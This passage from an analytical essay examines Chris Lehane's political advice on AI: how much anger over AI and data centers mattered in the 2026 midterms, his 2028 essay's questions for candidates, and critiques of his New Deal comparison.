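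Neither party had an obvious champion for Lehane's combination of fast development, wide access and a public share of the profits. Republicans who supported fast development had little interest in public ownership, while Democrats who wanted the public to share the profits mostly wanted to slow development down.

### How much AI mattered in November

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says anger over data centers helped them. TechCrunch reported that the cost of living was a bigger issue and that AI was not a dominant one, though data centers mattered a great deal in several races. Сизов (2026) republished TechCrunch's account in Ukrainian in *OpenAI вже намагається вплинути на вибори 2028 року в США*.

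Pre-election polls don't establish how much AI affected the vote. In a September CNN poll, more than 75% of people had fears and concerns about the growth of AI, and most voters in the polling that Lehane saw called it important to their choices. Someone can hold both views and still vote based on grocery prices. AI and the cost of living also overlap as issues, since many people who opposed a data center did so because of their electricity bills.

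The ballot measures are better evidence because voters were deciding only on data centers. According to Stan, they rejected data centers in 40 of 41 measures. Such votes tend to be held where opponents have already organized, so the national rejection rate would be lower, but a result that lopsided is hard to explain by selection alone.

### Lehane's advice for 2028

Lehane addressed his November essay, "2028: The AI Election", to people thinking of running for president. It is the closest he has come to judging his January advice, which was that candidates could win by supporting AI on the right terms. He concedes that opposing AI helped Democrats in the midterms, writing that they will need more in 2028 "than the opposition that helped them gain ground in 2026".

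He still thinks it won't work again. He told VandeHei and Allen that the midterms were "a bit of a movie trailer" for 2028 and that it won't be enough for candidates "just to say 'AI bad'". He reasons that more voters will have used AI by then, and that regular users trust it more than people who rarely use it. But people who trust AI are also more likely to use it. If that explains most of the difference, wider use will change fewer minds than he hopes.

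The essay lists five questions for candidates, which Stanciuc summarizes as safety and human control, taxes, children and jobs, affordability, and the race with China. Safety took up part of one sentence in the January agenda and now comes first. Under that heading, Lehane also insists that AI is "a machine, not a person" and predicts arguments over whether models have feelings or should have rights.

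Lehane again recommends a "third path", but the two extremes he rejects are now letting AI advance "without speed limits" and leaving control to "a self-appointed elite". A candidate who wanted mandatory limits on the speed of development would have been at one extreme in January but could fit Lehane's third path ten months later.

Much of the argument rests on polls, some of which Lehane says he ran himself. He gives no sample sizes, dates or question wording, so readers can't check them. He reports that voters prefer a candidate who leads their party in shaping AI policy to one who follows it, by a 25-point margin. Most people prefer leaders to followers on any subject, so a question worded this way is a poor measure of their views on AI. He also reports that 81% of voters say AI couldn't have a soul and 15% say it could, and offers this as evidence that the public wants people to stay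 in charge. But many voters could believe AI has no soul and still be happy to let it take charge of some tasks, such as driving.

Lehane's historical model is Franklin Roosevelt's 1932 campaign. He writes that industrialization had left millions feeling powerless, and that the New Deal gave them "more agency and economic power" when autocrats abroad were promising order. He wants a candidate to respond to AI in the same way.

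In TechCrunch, Kate Brennan, who leads work on AI policy and corporate power at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected to the comparison with the New Deal. She said the New Deal stands for the government's ability to benefit the public, whereas a private company wrote this essay to promote policies that would benefit itself. She called the metaphor ahistorical at best and harmful at worst. TechCrunch added that the original New Deal protected workers and restrained corporate power, and that it is less clear how Lehane would hold AI companies responsible for the disruption they cause.

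Brennan's point about motive is weaker than the one about content, because businessmen did help shape the New Deal. Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, published a plan in 1931 for industries to regulate themselves under federal supervision, and the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 resembled it. But the parts of the New Deal that lasted, such as Social Security, the right to join a union and the minimum wage, put legal obligations on employers, many of whom fought them. A candidate who took the comparison seriously would have to ask what AI companies should be made to do against their will, and Lehane is unlikely to provide the answer.
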